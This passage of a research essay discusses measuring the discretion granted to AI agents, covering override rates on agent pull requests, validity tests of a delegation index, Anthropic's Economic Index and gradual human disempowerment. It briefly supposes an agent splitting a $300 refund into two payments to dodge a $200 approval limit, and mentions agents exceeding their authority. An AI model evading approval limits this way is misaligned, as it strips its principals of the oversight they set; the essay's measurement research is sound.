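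Edits before acceptance were about equally common for agents and humans. Projects merged 54.9 percent of accepted agent pull requests without revision, compared with 58.5 percent of human ones. A count of overrides should also include revisions that agents made on a reviewer's instructions. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 26 percent of human review comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent. A reviewer who tells an agent to redo its work has overridden it, although the project's history may list the agent as the author of the revision.

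The same problem affects fixes after merging. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. A later fix touched some of the same files in 22.9 percent of cases, but only 4.5 percent received a fix for a problem the original change had introduced. Counting every fix to the same files would have overstated the rate fivefold. The odds of a fix for an introduced problem were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones in the same projects.

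The same agent wrote 69.6 percent of those fixes, and humans wrote 27.4 percent. Counting only the fixes that humans wrote gives an override rate of about 1.2 percent. Counting every fix gives 4.5 percent, which is too high if agents found some of the problems themselves. The true rate for this kind of override is probably between the two. Narrowing the range would require a record of who requested each fix.

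A broader measure is how long code lasts before anyone changes it, but the results depend heavily on the method. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that named elements of code lasted a median of 3 days before removal when agents introduced them, compared with 34 days when humans did. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed individual lines and found that agents' code was changed no sooner than human code in the same projects.

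Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of a survival analysis on 854,139 lines of code to test how much the choice of method matters. Code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method rarely reversed this result. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, 15 of 22 versions showed its code changing sooner than human code when the analysis treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when it allowed for lines in the same project changing together. A researcher who uses survival to measure overrides should therefore fix the method in advance. Most changes to old code are still not overrides, because programmers also rewrite code to add features. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) makes a similar point about reverts, which can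 result from a redesign.

### Comparing overrides with the index

The correlation between the discretion index and the override rate across many grants could be positive, negative or close to zero, even if both measures were accurate. An agent with more open decisions has more chances to displease its principal, but principals may also give more discretion to agents they seldom have to correct.

Overrides are more useful when sorted by the part of the grant they concern. Suppose the refund agent's manager overrides 20 decisions in a month. Eleven concern evidence of a fault or late claims, which the text leaves to the agent, and four concern paying before the item comes back, which the text never mentions. Three are refunds for gift cards, which the text forbids. In the other two, the manager approved a refund and later changed their mind. The first 15 are signs of drift, because the agent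 used its discretion in ways the manager disliked. The gift card refunds are disobedience, and the last two are not evidence about the agent.

Each count needs its own denominator, since the agent may decide hundreds of questions about evidence for every gift card it sees. The coder should also look for overrides that cluster on a matter marked as settled. Such a cluster means either that the agent is breaking a clear rule or that the rule was less clear than the coder thought.

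## Testing whether the index measures discretion

Overrides depend on how closely people watch an agent, so they cannot show whether the index measures discretion. A score is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure, and many scores do not. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, cites research showing that measures of fairness routinely measured something other than their stated targets.

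Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face, and they propose a four-level framework based on social-science theory. Such frameworks usually separate a broad idea, a precise definition, a scoring procedure and the scores. For the refund agent, the broad idea is freedom to decide, the definition is the room to choose that the limits leave, the procedure is the codebook and formula, and the score is 0.257.

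Whether an index measures discretion is a separate question from how to define discretion. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon note that formal theorists equate a government agency's autonomy with its discretion, while historians also consider its reputation, its networks and its ability to change what others want. An index based on grants of authority leaves out reputation by definition, so that omission is not a measurement error. The index is valid if a score such as 0.257 reflects the definition that the researcher chose.

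| Test | Usual name | A result that would count against the index |
|---|---|---|
| The highest and lowest scores make sense | Face validity | A law that leaves a great deal open scores zero |
| The score covers the whole definition and nothing else | Content validity | Important kinds of limit never affect it |
| It agrees with other measures of discretion, and less with measures of other things | Convergent and discriminant validity | It follows text length more closely than expert judgment |
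| It moves as well-supported theories predict | Construct validity | Several secure predictions fail |
| Different coders get the same score from the same text | Reliability | Two teams rank the same laws differently |

### Extreme scores and missing content

Bolton and Thrower checked two laws at opposite ends of Epstein and O'Halloran's scale against the original documents. The Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 scored zero, which would mean that none of its provisions delegated authority. But the act capped the number of federal civilian employees and let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacancies between agencies as he thought necessary. It also let the Secretary of the Treasury exempt corporations from some tax requirements.

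The 1961 appropriation for the Inter-American Program, which funded development projects in Latin America, received a 1.00, the score for a law with no constraints. Yet the law barred loans at interest rates that the Inter-American Development Bank considered excessive, and in its report on the law, the Senate committee demanded an account of the loans twice a year.

The errors have different causes. The summary in *Congressional Quarterly* presumably left out the budget director's powers. The limit on interest rates would not have counted even if the coder had seen it, because it restricts the content of decisions rather than the procedure. The reporting duty would have counted, but it would have lowered the score only from 1.00 to 0.93 (13/14). Bolton and Thrower chose these laws to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. McCann and Shipan's results, however,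 suggest that most of the 25 zeros miss some delegation.

Lowande and Shipan (2021) point out in *Where Is Presidential Power?* that the summaries also became shorter over the years, while laws became longer. This could create a false trend, but it probably doesn't explain the rise in constraints up to 1992, since a shorter summary would tend to mention fewer kinds of constraint. A researcher studying AI agents can avoid this problem by coding each agent's full configuration files instead of having a model summarize them first.

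Bolton and Thrower object to the small sample partly because Congress may pass different kinds of law under divided government, which would make the averages less comparable. If Congress passed more tax laws, for example, the average index would fall even if it treated each subject as before. The index also cannot show Congress taking discretion away, because a law that only removes powers scores zero. For AI agents, it helps to follow the same projects over time and score the whole configuration at each date, so that deleting a power lowers the next score.

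The equal weighting of provisions is harder to fix. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *A database to track the administrative state like never before*, 37 percent of more than 56,000 delegations cited in federal regulations are general grants of power, and regulations cite one section on the Treasury almost 4,000 times. The foundation campaigns against broad delegation, and citations are a crude measure of importance, but a single provision can clearly support many rules.

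Even a short prohibition can leave several decisions open. *Legislating for Litigation* gives the example of a law that simply bans gender discrimination in employment. Someone else then has to decide whether it covers independent contractors, whether religious institutions are exempt and whether the discrimination has to be intentional. A count of provisions would record these three decisions as one at most.

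### Agreement between coders

The coders' results for Bolton and Thrower's own measure, budget per page of committee instructions, had a correlation of 0.98. Such high agreement is unsurprising, because the coders only recorded dollar amounts and counted pages to the nearest half page. It shows that they followed the same rule, but the rule could still measure something other than discretion.

Deciding whether a provision delegates takes judgment, and Lowande and Shipan consider hand coding of legislation difficult to replicate. A study of AI agents should report coders' agreement on the final index as well as on single provisions, because small differences between coders may cancel out or add up.

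### Asking people how much discretion there is

Another approach is to ask the people who exercise discretion how much they have. *A new measure of US public agency policy discretion* (Smith and Yackee, 2024) uses surveys of the heads of US state agencies from 1978 to 2018. It defines discretion as the area in which an agency can make major policy decisions independently of elected executives, legislators and interest groups. Agency heads reported how much influence they thought each of these had, and Smith and Yackee used trigonometry to convert the answers into an area, producing 8,955 scores.

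Agencies scored higher if the public elected their leaders or if politicians had less control over how their leaders were appointed. Scores were lower in specialized policy fields, where interest groups have more influence. These results fit the theory, but the result for specialized fields is close to automatic because interest groups' influence is part of the score.

The study's abstract mentions no comparison between its index and scores coded from statutes. The two measures could easily disagree even if both were sound. A legislature might write a narrow law and then ignore the agency. The agency's head would then feel independent but have little to decide. Pressure from interest groups also doesn't appear in a statute. But as Smith and Yackee note, agency leaders make decisions based on their own understanding of their discretion, so their perceptions may predict behavior better than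 the statute's text does.

Lowande and Shipan compared a survey measure of discretion with one measure based on statutes and another based on appropriations. They gave 128 scholars, mostly political scientists and lawyers, 20 random pairs of policy areas each and asked in which area of each pair the US president had more discretion. The resulting scores for 54 areas were unrelated to either of the other measures. They see this as evidence that they measured the president's discretion and not that of agencies. They may be right, but they also say that agency discretion might be one component of presidential discretion, since presidents can instruct many agencies. In that case, one would expect at least a small positive correlation. Its absence could also mean that one of the measures is poor.

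For AI agents, the best counterpart may be the principal's perception, which a survey could measure by asking users how much they think they have left the agent to decide. But *Let the Agent Do It?* found that practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see, so users' answers would be a weak test of the index, though a useful measure of whether people know how much discretion they have granted.

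### Can confirming a theory validate the measure?

Political scientists often validate a measure by checking that it confirms an accepted theory. They commonly use the ally principle, which predicts that legislators give more discretion to an executive who shares their goals. Bolton and Thrower found that agencies had less discretion when the President's opponents controlled the chamber of Congress that issued the instructions, and they called this strong validation. They put the difference at 19 to 28 percent, but their regressions use logarithms, so the coefficients correspond to a difference of about 16 to 24 percent.

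But studies of perceived discretion do not consistently support the ally principle. *Clerks or Kings?* (Palus and Yackee, 2016) used surveys of more than 6,000 state agency heads and found that they perceived slightly less discretion when they were politically aligned with elected officials. *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy* (Palus and Yackee, 2017) suggests that officials feel more pressure to conform when they serve politicians of their own party. *Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Separation of Powers* (2016) found a more complicated pattern in federal cabinet departments.

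| Study | Measure | Discretion under alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and O'Halloran | Index coded from laws | Higher when one party holds Congress and the presidency |
| Bolton and Thrower | Budget per page of instructions | Higher when one party holds the chamber and the presidency |
| Vannoni and colleagues | Delegation to governors, from grammar rules | Higher when one party controls the state government |
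| Palus and Yackee | Perceptions of state agency heads | Slightly lower when agency heads and elected officials are aligned |
| *Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Separation of Powers* | Perceptions in federal departments | Higher with closer alignment to Congress than to the President; lower when an agency's goals diverge from the President's |

The studies examine different alignments, and an official can feel pressure from allies who wrote a generous law, so the studies don't flatly contradict each other. Palus and Yackee take their results as evidence against the ally principle, but a researcher who takes the principle as the standard would have to doubt their measure instead, and the results alone can't show who is right.

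One confirmed prediction is only weak evidence that a measure is valid. Suppose a theory and a measure each have a 50 percent chance of being right. If both are right, the predicted result appears 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it appears half the time, by luck. Seeing that result raises the chance that the measure is valid from 50 to only 58 percent. If other evidence had already made the theory 95 percent certain, the chance would rise to 64 percent. Five independent confirmed predictions, from theories that were each 95 percent certain, would raise it to about 94 percent.

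Confirming a theory can help to validate a measure, but only if the theory has support from elsewhere and researchers make several predictions in advance and count failed ones against the measure. Bolton and Thrower expected agencies that deal with defense and foreign affairs to have more discretion, but their estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They then found that party conflict reduced discretion less for these agencies. They called this strong support for the theory, although the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Agencies more insulated from the President had less discretion overall, which Bolton and Thrower had apparently not expected. They suggested that less insulated agencies have larger portfolios, which Congress can't constrain in detail. That explanation is reasonable, but if researchers respond to each failed prediction only with a new explanation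 of Congress, their tests can't show that the measure is wrong.

Some theories can't be used to test an index. *Legislating for Litigation* reports that different theories predicted that laws enforced mainly through lawsuits would be vaguer, more specific, or no different. It found that these laws were about twice as specific, but any result would have agreed with one of the theories.

Predictions that follow from the definition of discretion are safer. For example, if a principal takes away a power and changes nothing else, the score should fall. Researchers can rarely run such tests on statutes, because Congress will not enact randomly varied versions of a law. In *What is the Effect of Statutory Discretion on Agency Loss?*, Vakilifathi (2018) observed that prominent research assumed that narrower statutes keep agencies closer to the legislature's goals, and that nobody had verified this.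 With AI agents, researchers can run the same agent under two different grants of power and compare the scores.

### What is new when the delegate is an AI model

The same grant can leave more real discretion to a more capable model. The refund agent is allowed to dispute a card chargeback if it thinks the shop would win, and its index would be 0.257 whichever model it runs on. A weak model might manage only to fill in the bank's form. A strong one could compare the customer's photos with those from earlier claims, study the bank's past decisions and write a different argument for each case.

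In the extreme case, a delegate can't make any choices. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats a thermostat's setting as a minimal mandate because a person chooses it and can change it, but holds that this mandate doesn't make the thermostat an agent. Adding "use your judgment" to its instructions would raise its score on the index, but the thermostat still couldn't exercise judgment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which an AI agent has the ability and permission to do a task but doesn't know enough to judge which other agents could do it.

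Stronger models may also find more ways around a limit. The manager has to approve refunds above $200, but if the payment software checks each refund separately, an inventive agent could pay a $300 claim in two parts.

The index can still correctly measure what the principal granted, even if a more capable agent can do more with the same grant. Statutes have a milder version of this problem, since an agency with more staff and expertise can do more with the same law. If the average index stayed at 0.25 for three years while models improved, AI agents could still be deciding much more in practice. Capability can also be a confounder, meaning that it affects both discretion and the number of mistakes. Principals may grant more discretion to stronger models, which also make fewer mistakes, so discretion could appear to prevent mistakes. Researchers should therefore record the model with each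 score and use the same model throughout each comparison.

Training has the opposite effect, because it adds limits that the grant doesn't state. The refund agent is allowed to test different ways of presenting refund offers, and its instructions don't forbid it from falsely claiming that an offer ends in ten minutes, but many models would probably refuse to do so. Vendors' guardrails can also add limits. A coder could look for such limits by listing the actions that human readers think the grant allows and checking which of those actions several models never take.

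People may also write text to improve a score. A company that faces an audit or a legal cap would have a reason to do this, whereas Congress had no reason to write laws with Epstein and O'Halloran's index in mind, because the index came later. Suppose the shop adds token constraints of seven new types to the refund agent's existing provisions, such as a duty to consult the warehouse about collections on public holidays. The grant would then contain 12 of the 14 types, and its index would fall from 0.257 to 0.40 × 2/14, or 0.057, though the agent would keep nearly all its discretion. Token constraints of all 14 types would reduce the index to zero.

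One defense against padding is to check the logs and report how many of the constraints ever applied. Another is to compare the index with the share of decisions left open to the agent, using a list of decisions the company hasn't seen. If the index falls sharply after the score starts to matter but the share of open decisions doesn't, padding is a likely explanation.

### A validation study

The design proposed below compares pairs of grants that differ in one provision, which rules out most other explanations for a difference. Public configuration files are a good source of pairs because projects usually keep old versions. A random sample of real one-provision edits would show how the index performs on changes people actually make, whereas a researcher who invented the edits might choose ones that favor the index.

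The table shows how the index would respond to five possible edits to the refund agent's grant, starting from 0.257.

| Edit | New index | Likely effect on discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Require a photo as evidence, instead of letting the agent decide | 0.225 | Narrower |
| Make the agent consult the warehouse before it books a courier | 0.229 | Slightly narrower |
| Allow store credit of only $5 or $10, instead of any fair amount | 0.257 | Narrower |
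| Require the manager's approval for store credit above $50 | 0.257 | Narrower |
| Begin every reply with the customer's name | 0.245 | Almost unchanged |

The index doesn't reflect either limit on store credit, and it falls after an edit that hardly matters. It also gives consulting the warehouse nearly as much weight as losing control over evidence. If most real edits resemble these, the index will measure discretion poorly.

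Two coders would score both versions of each grant. Experts who had not seen the scores would then read the versions in random order and choose the one that leaves the agent more to decide, or mark them as equal. For refunds, shop managers and experienced clerks would be at least as useful as scholars. Some experts should know nothing about theories of delegation. Lowande and Shipan worried that political scientists' answers might reproduce the theories they knew, so they repeated the analysis without the political scientists and got similar results.

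The same method can rank grants for different jobs. In Lowande and Shipan's model, the probability that expert k picks item j over item i is:

probability = exp(q_k × (d_j − d_i)) / (1 + exp(q_k × (d_j − d_i)))

Here d is the amount of discretion, and q reflects how much the expert agrees with the others. If two grants differ by one unit of d, an expert with a q of 1 picks the one with more discretion 73 percent of the time, while an expert with a q of 0 picks at random.

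The study should also measure how widely the agent's behavior can vary under each version. Anderson and Potoski (2013), in *How Administrative Procedures Shape Agency Policy and Its Variability*, suggest that procedures could affect the range of options open to a government agency as well as politicians' influence over it. To test the range open to an AI agent, the researcher could run each version with several models, adding a sentence that favors customers in half the runs and one that favors the shop in the other half. Simply repeating the task could miss this range, because training can make a model choose the same option every time. The difference in average refund between the two halves would indicate how much discretion the grant leaves the agent. The researcher should count separately any runs in which the agent breaks a written limit.

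The number of pairs a study needs depends on which measure the index is compared with. A word count is a reasonable choice because it takes much less work. Suppose the index matches the experts and the word count doesn't on 20 percent of pairs, and the reverse is true on 10 percent. The study would then need about 230 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 240 pairs, each from a different project, and five experts per pair, it would need 1,200 judgments, or 20 each from 60 experts. Lowande and Shipan had a response rate of 74 percent, and at that rate the study would have to invite about 80 people.

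The behavioral test could use 60 randomly chosen pairs. Running two versions of each grant with three models, ten cases and two added sentences would take 7,200 runs, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues used to study how often agents exceed their authority.

Before collecting any data, the researcher should publish the results that would count against the index:

- It matches the experts no more often than the word count does.
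- It changes as much for edits that experts consider trivial as for edits they consider important.
- Edits that lower it do not reduce the range of the agent's behavior.
- Two teams of coders often disagree about which version has the higher score.
- The range of behavior ranks the two versions differently when a stronger model replaces a weaker one.

If the experts mostly disagree, the study can't test the index, and the researcher should first work on the definition of discretion. If the index fails because it weights all provisions equally, the share of open decisions may be a better measure, so the coders should score the same pairs on it. If there is a reversal with stronger models, the researcher could still use the index to compare grants to the same model, but not grants to models of different generations.

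## Combining many AI agents into a yearly series

To measure how much decision-making a society hands over to AI agents, researchers would need more than a valid score for single grants. They would have to score many grants each year and combine the results. The same scores can show a fall or a large rise, depending on the method of combining them.

### Which agents to count

Epstein and O'Halloran could use an existing list of important laws, but nobody keeps a list of AI agents, and agents are hard to count. On a busy day the refund agent may start three copies of itself, and if each copy counted, the shop would seem to have quadrupled its delegation even though its instructions hadn't changed. It is better to count grants of discretion, treating one principal and one job as one agent however many copies are running. For programming agents, where the request matters more than the standing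 instructions, a researcher could randomly select one task per project each year.

The sample should come from organizations and households in general. Public GitHub projects are the easiest to collect, but they represent only programmers who publish their configuration files. A random sample could miss the few agents that control very large budgets, so a study should try to include all of those and sample the rest.

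### What to weight by

Three invented agents show how much the weights matter.

| AI agent | Discretion index | Actions per year | Money it handles per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 0.257 | 50,000 | $300,000 |
| Programming agent | 0.10 | 2,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Purchasing agent | 0.50 | 1,000 | $10,000,000 |

The average index is 0.29 if every agent counts equally, 0.10 if agents are weighted by how many actions they take, and 0.49 if they are weighted by how much money they spend. A series weighted by actions would largely describe programming, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls in Anthropic's February study. Weighting by spending ignores agents that make decisions without spending money, such as one that screens job applicants.

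Agents could also be weighted by the hours they work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. But a faster model finishes the same job in fewer hours, so upgrading to one would reduce an agent's weight.

Weighting by consequence is closest to what most people care about, but consequences have no natural unit, so a coder would have to compare a wrongly refused refund with a wrongly rejected job application. Equal weights per grant are probably best for the main series, with a second series weighted by money and a separate count of agents that can take serious actions nobody can undo.

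### Mean or total?

Suppose a society has 100 AI agents in year one, each with an index of 0.40. In year two, those 100 agents score 0.50, and 900 new ones score 0.20.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the original 100 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average of the 900 new agents | – | 0.20 |
| Mean of all agents | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Total of all scores | 40 | 230 |

The mean falls by almost half, although every original agent gained discretion and nobody took any away. The fall has two parts:

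change in mean = gain of the original agents + effect of the newcomers

−0.17 = (0.50 − 0.40) + 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.50) = 0.10 − 0.27

The total rises almost sixfold, and new agents account for 180 of the 190 added points. A newspaper could accurately report that people are giving the typical agent less discretion, giving agents far more discretion overall, or loosening their control over the agents they already have.

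The mean is the right measure of the typical grant, while the total is closer to how much decision-making people have handed over. But the total is rough. Each score is a share of provisions, so adding scores treats ten agents at 0.05 as equal to one at 0.50, whatever they decide. The total also has no upper limit, so it will nearly always rise while the number of agents is growing. A study that reports the total should also give the number of agents.

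### Fixed panels and chained indexes

A fixed panel follows the same agents every year. Here it would contain the original 100 agents, and its index would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, or from 100 to 125 if year one is set at 100. This isolates changes in the discretion principals give to agents they already have. The panel becomes less useful over time because some of its agents will shut down and the rest will increasingly differ from the agents people are newly setting up.

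Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when new products replace old ones. One solution is a chained index, which compares each pair of neighboring years using only the items present in both:

link = total score this year of agents present in both years / their total score last year

chained index this year = chained index last year × link

The first link is 50/40, or 1.25, so the chained index also reaches 125 in year two. Suppose that in year three the original agents stay at 0.50 and the 900 newer ones rise from 0.20 to 0.22. The fixed panel stays at 125 because it leaves out the newer agents. The chained index includes them, so its next link is 248/230 and the index rises to about 135.

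Chaining can mislead too. Suppose every agent starts at 0.20, rises to 0.25 in its second year as its principal relaxes, and is then replaced by a new agent. The mean would be the same every year, but each link would be 1.25, and after five years the chained index would have passed 300. This could easily happen with AI agents, because people often start cautiously and replace their software often. The chained index should therefore be reported with the mean. If the index keeps rising and the mean doesn't, principals are giving each agent more discretion over its lifetime but starting new agents with no more than before.

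A researcher also has to decide when an upgraded agent still counts as the same agent. The simplest rule is to keep it in the panel as long as the principal and the job stay the same, and to record the change of model.

### Anthropic's Economic Index

The nearest existing series is Anthropic's Economic Index, which has tracked how people use Claude since early 2025. It measures conversations and does not code grants. An AI model sorts each conversation into one of five modes. In the *directive* mode, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, the user also hands over the task but gives feedback along the way. Anthropic groups these two as automation and the other three as augmentation: *task iteration* (working on something together), *learning* (asking for explanations) and *validation* (asking for comments on one's own work).

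The table gives the results for Claude.ai, the chat product. The autonomy score, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, runs from 1 to 5.

| Sample | Directive | All automation | Autonomy | Change in method or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | – | First sample |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | – | New classifier (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 3.38 | New classifier (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
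| February 2026 | about 32% | 44% | 3.41 | New occupation codes; adverts brought in new users |

The rise in the directive share to 39 percent attracted attention as a possible sign that people were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks. To check whether the new classifier had caused it, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, ran the previous one, Sonnet 3.7, on the August conversations and found 45 percent automation instead of 49. Directive use still rose significantly across many kinds of work, so a change in tasks was not the main cause. But about half of the 8-point rise in automation since January may have come from the classifier, if the one used in January behaved like Sonnet 3.7. Appel and colleagues also accept that a change in who was using Claude could explain some of the increase.

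In *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) found that the trend had reversed, with the directive share dropping 7 points in three months. It suggested that new features such as memory and file creation had encouraged people to work with Claude more closely, and concluded that the long-term trend was still toward automation. However, it had changed the classifier again, and noted only that such changes tend to have modest effects. Automation fell by 4 points, the same difference that the previous classifier change had made in the August data, so that fall may not be real. The classifier change is less likely to explain the 7-point drop in directive use.

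Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary that includes the report's tables, puts automation at 44 percent for February 2026. Feedback loops made up about 12 percent of conversations among both newer and longer-standing users, which leaves about 32 percent for the directive mode. After one large rise and one large fall, directive use seems to have leveled off somewhat above where it began, but this is too little data to establish a trend.

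### Directive use and autonomy

The directive share is a poor measure of discretion. Anthropic's example is "Translate this paragraph into French", which is fully directive but leaves Claude little to decide. The autonomy score is a better measure because it rates how far the user delegates decision-making. The two measures can also rank platforms differently. In November 2025, 64 percent of the requests that businesses and developers sent through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai, yet Anthropic found that Claude.ai users gave the model more autonomy on average.

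Between November and February, the average autonomy score rose by about 0.02 points while automation fell slightly. The rise is statistically significant, as almost any difference would be with around a million conversations in each sample, but it is too small to matter. Several other things also changed between the samples. Anthropic (2026) notes in its March report, *Learning curves*, that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because of school holidays, and that the sample week overlapped with its Super Bowl advertisements.

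The arrival of new users is a real case of the problem in the worked example. On Claude.ai, 38.1 percent of newer users' conversations were directive, compared with 29.4 percent for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. In Claude Code, however, newcomers used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with 40 percent for experienced users. Suppose newcomers went from 40 to 60 percent of use in both products and nobody changed their habits. The directive share on Claude.ai would rise from about 33 to 35 percent, and the auto-approval rate in Claude Code would fall from 32 to 28 percent. The change in the mix of users would look like growing trust on Claude.ai and growing caution in Claude Code.

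Anthropic suspects that something like this kept the typical Claude Code turn at 40 to 55 seconds for months. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) still grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. A yearly series should therefore include the whole distribution of scores, because a few principals may grant far more discretion while the median stays the same.

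The June 2026 report comes closest to separating these effects. Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, its product for office tasks. About a third of the gap arose because people used Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest because they delegated more when producing the same thing. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points, so the product seems to matter apart from the model. If people keep moving from chat to Claude Code, a series that covers only chat will miss much of the growth in delegation.

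The June report also replaced the earlier week-long samples with continuous sampling, which is clearly better for a yearly series. Tax questions, for example, were about eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. But the report combines chat with Cowork and mostly compares products and outputs, so its main text doesn't extend the earlier averages. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the index still listed June 26 as its latest update.

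### What the index leaves out

The Economic Index covers only part of one provider's traffic. Its API figures exclude requests that reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. People who choose Claude may also delegate differently from people who choose other models.

Each record in the API data is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer task, and Anthropic has no reliable way to join these records into sessions. Claude Code splits programming work into many small requests, so as programming moves to the API, the number of records can grow much faster than the number of tasks. The published results also leave out users' permissions and configuration files, so a conversation may show that someone asked for a refund policy, but not that the agent could have issued the refunds.

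AI agents that instruct other AI agents are harder to handle. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work, one of which already includes orchestrating other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent, with an index of 0.50, writes instructions for five others that score 0.20 each. Counting all six would triple the total from 0.50 to 1.50 and halve the mean to 0.25, although people would have granted no new discretion. The main series should count only grants that come from a person or an organization, and treat the instructions that agents write as a use of the discretion they already have. A second figure could give the share of running agents that take their instructions from another agent. If that share grew quickly, a series based on human grants would cover less and less of what agents do.

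### Disclosure and surveys that would help

Vendors could fill many of these gaps without publishing anyone's files. They could apply a public codebook to private grants and release the average index, the distribution of scores and the number of grants, by product and permission mode. They should also report these figures separately for customers who were present the year before, which is all a chained index requires. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of aggregate usage data. The same arrangement could let researchers apply a delegation codebook to configurations they never see. Other vendors would have to take part, as Anthropic hoped they would when it launched its own index, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

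Surveys can cover agents from every vendor. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews with people at 58 companies, but all of them used Claude. A national survey could instead draw organizations from a business register, ask each to list its AI agents and their budgets, and code the grants for a few of those agents. Surveying half of the organizations again the next year would provide the matched pairs for a chained index, and replacing the other half would bring in recent adopters.

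Linking surveys to usage data would be better still. The June report did this for about 9,700 people, using up to 20 sessions from each. Of these people, 12 percent were women and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, so the sample doesn't represent the public. The survey asked respondents what share of their work AI could do. For a series on discretion, it would be most useful to also ask which decisions they had let an agent make that year and who used to make them.

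### Does more delegation mean less human influence?

The main reason to want such a series is the worry that people could gradually lose influence over society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, governments and companies will have less need to keep people satisfied, and people will have less money and leverage to object. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one follows its instructions.

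Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. A researcher could use coded grants to calculate a version of the spending measure by adding up what each agent may spend without approval. The refund agent, for example, may issue up to $24,000 a year in store credit.

A matched series could also test part of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, who expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that give AI systems more control. If they are right, tightly limited agents should gain discretion fastest in the most competitive industries, or the firms that keep them tightly limited should shrink. If the chained index leveled off in those industries while models kept improving, that would be evidence against the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026),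 a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. The fall in directive use in late 2025, if it was real, suggests that delegation need not rise steadily even when capabilities do.

But a rising total wouldn't show that people were losing influence. Agents may be making some decisions that nobody made before. If the shop never had the staff to dispute chargebacks, letting the agent do so adds to the total without taking a decision away from anyone. Delegation can also increase a person's influence, as when a tenant who can't afford a lawyer has an AI agent contest an unfair charge. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests as one way to strengthen human influence. And principals can add limits when they delegate, as Congress did after the war.

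People could also lose influence while the index stayed low. An agent that processes insurance claims by fixed rules has almost no discretion, but it can still replace the clerks who did the job, who then lose whatever bargaining power they had. Kulveit and colleagues consider dependence on human labor the more important of the two safeguards, and a discretion index doesn't measure it, so the series would have to appear beside figures such as labor's share of national income.

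Written limits may also weaken if people don't have time to check everything their agents do. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. The employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response, and their own output has risen, so it isn't clear that they have less influence over their work than before.

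Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell helpful augmentation from a harmful loss of influence. A survey could at least ask whether the principal still has the staff to resume making each decision itself. Two shops could grant their agents the same discretion even though only one still employs an experienced refund clerk.
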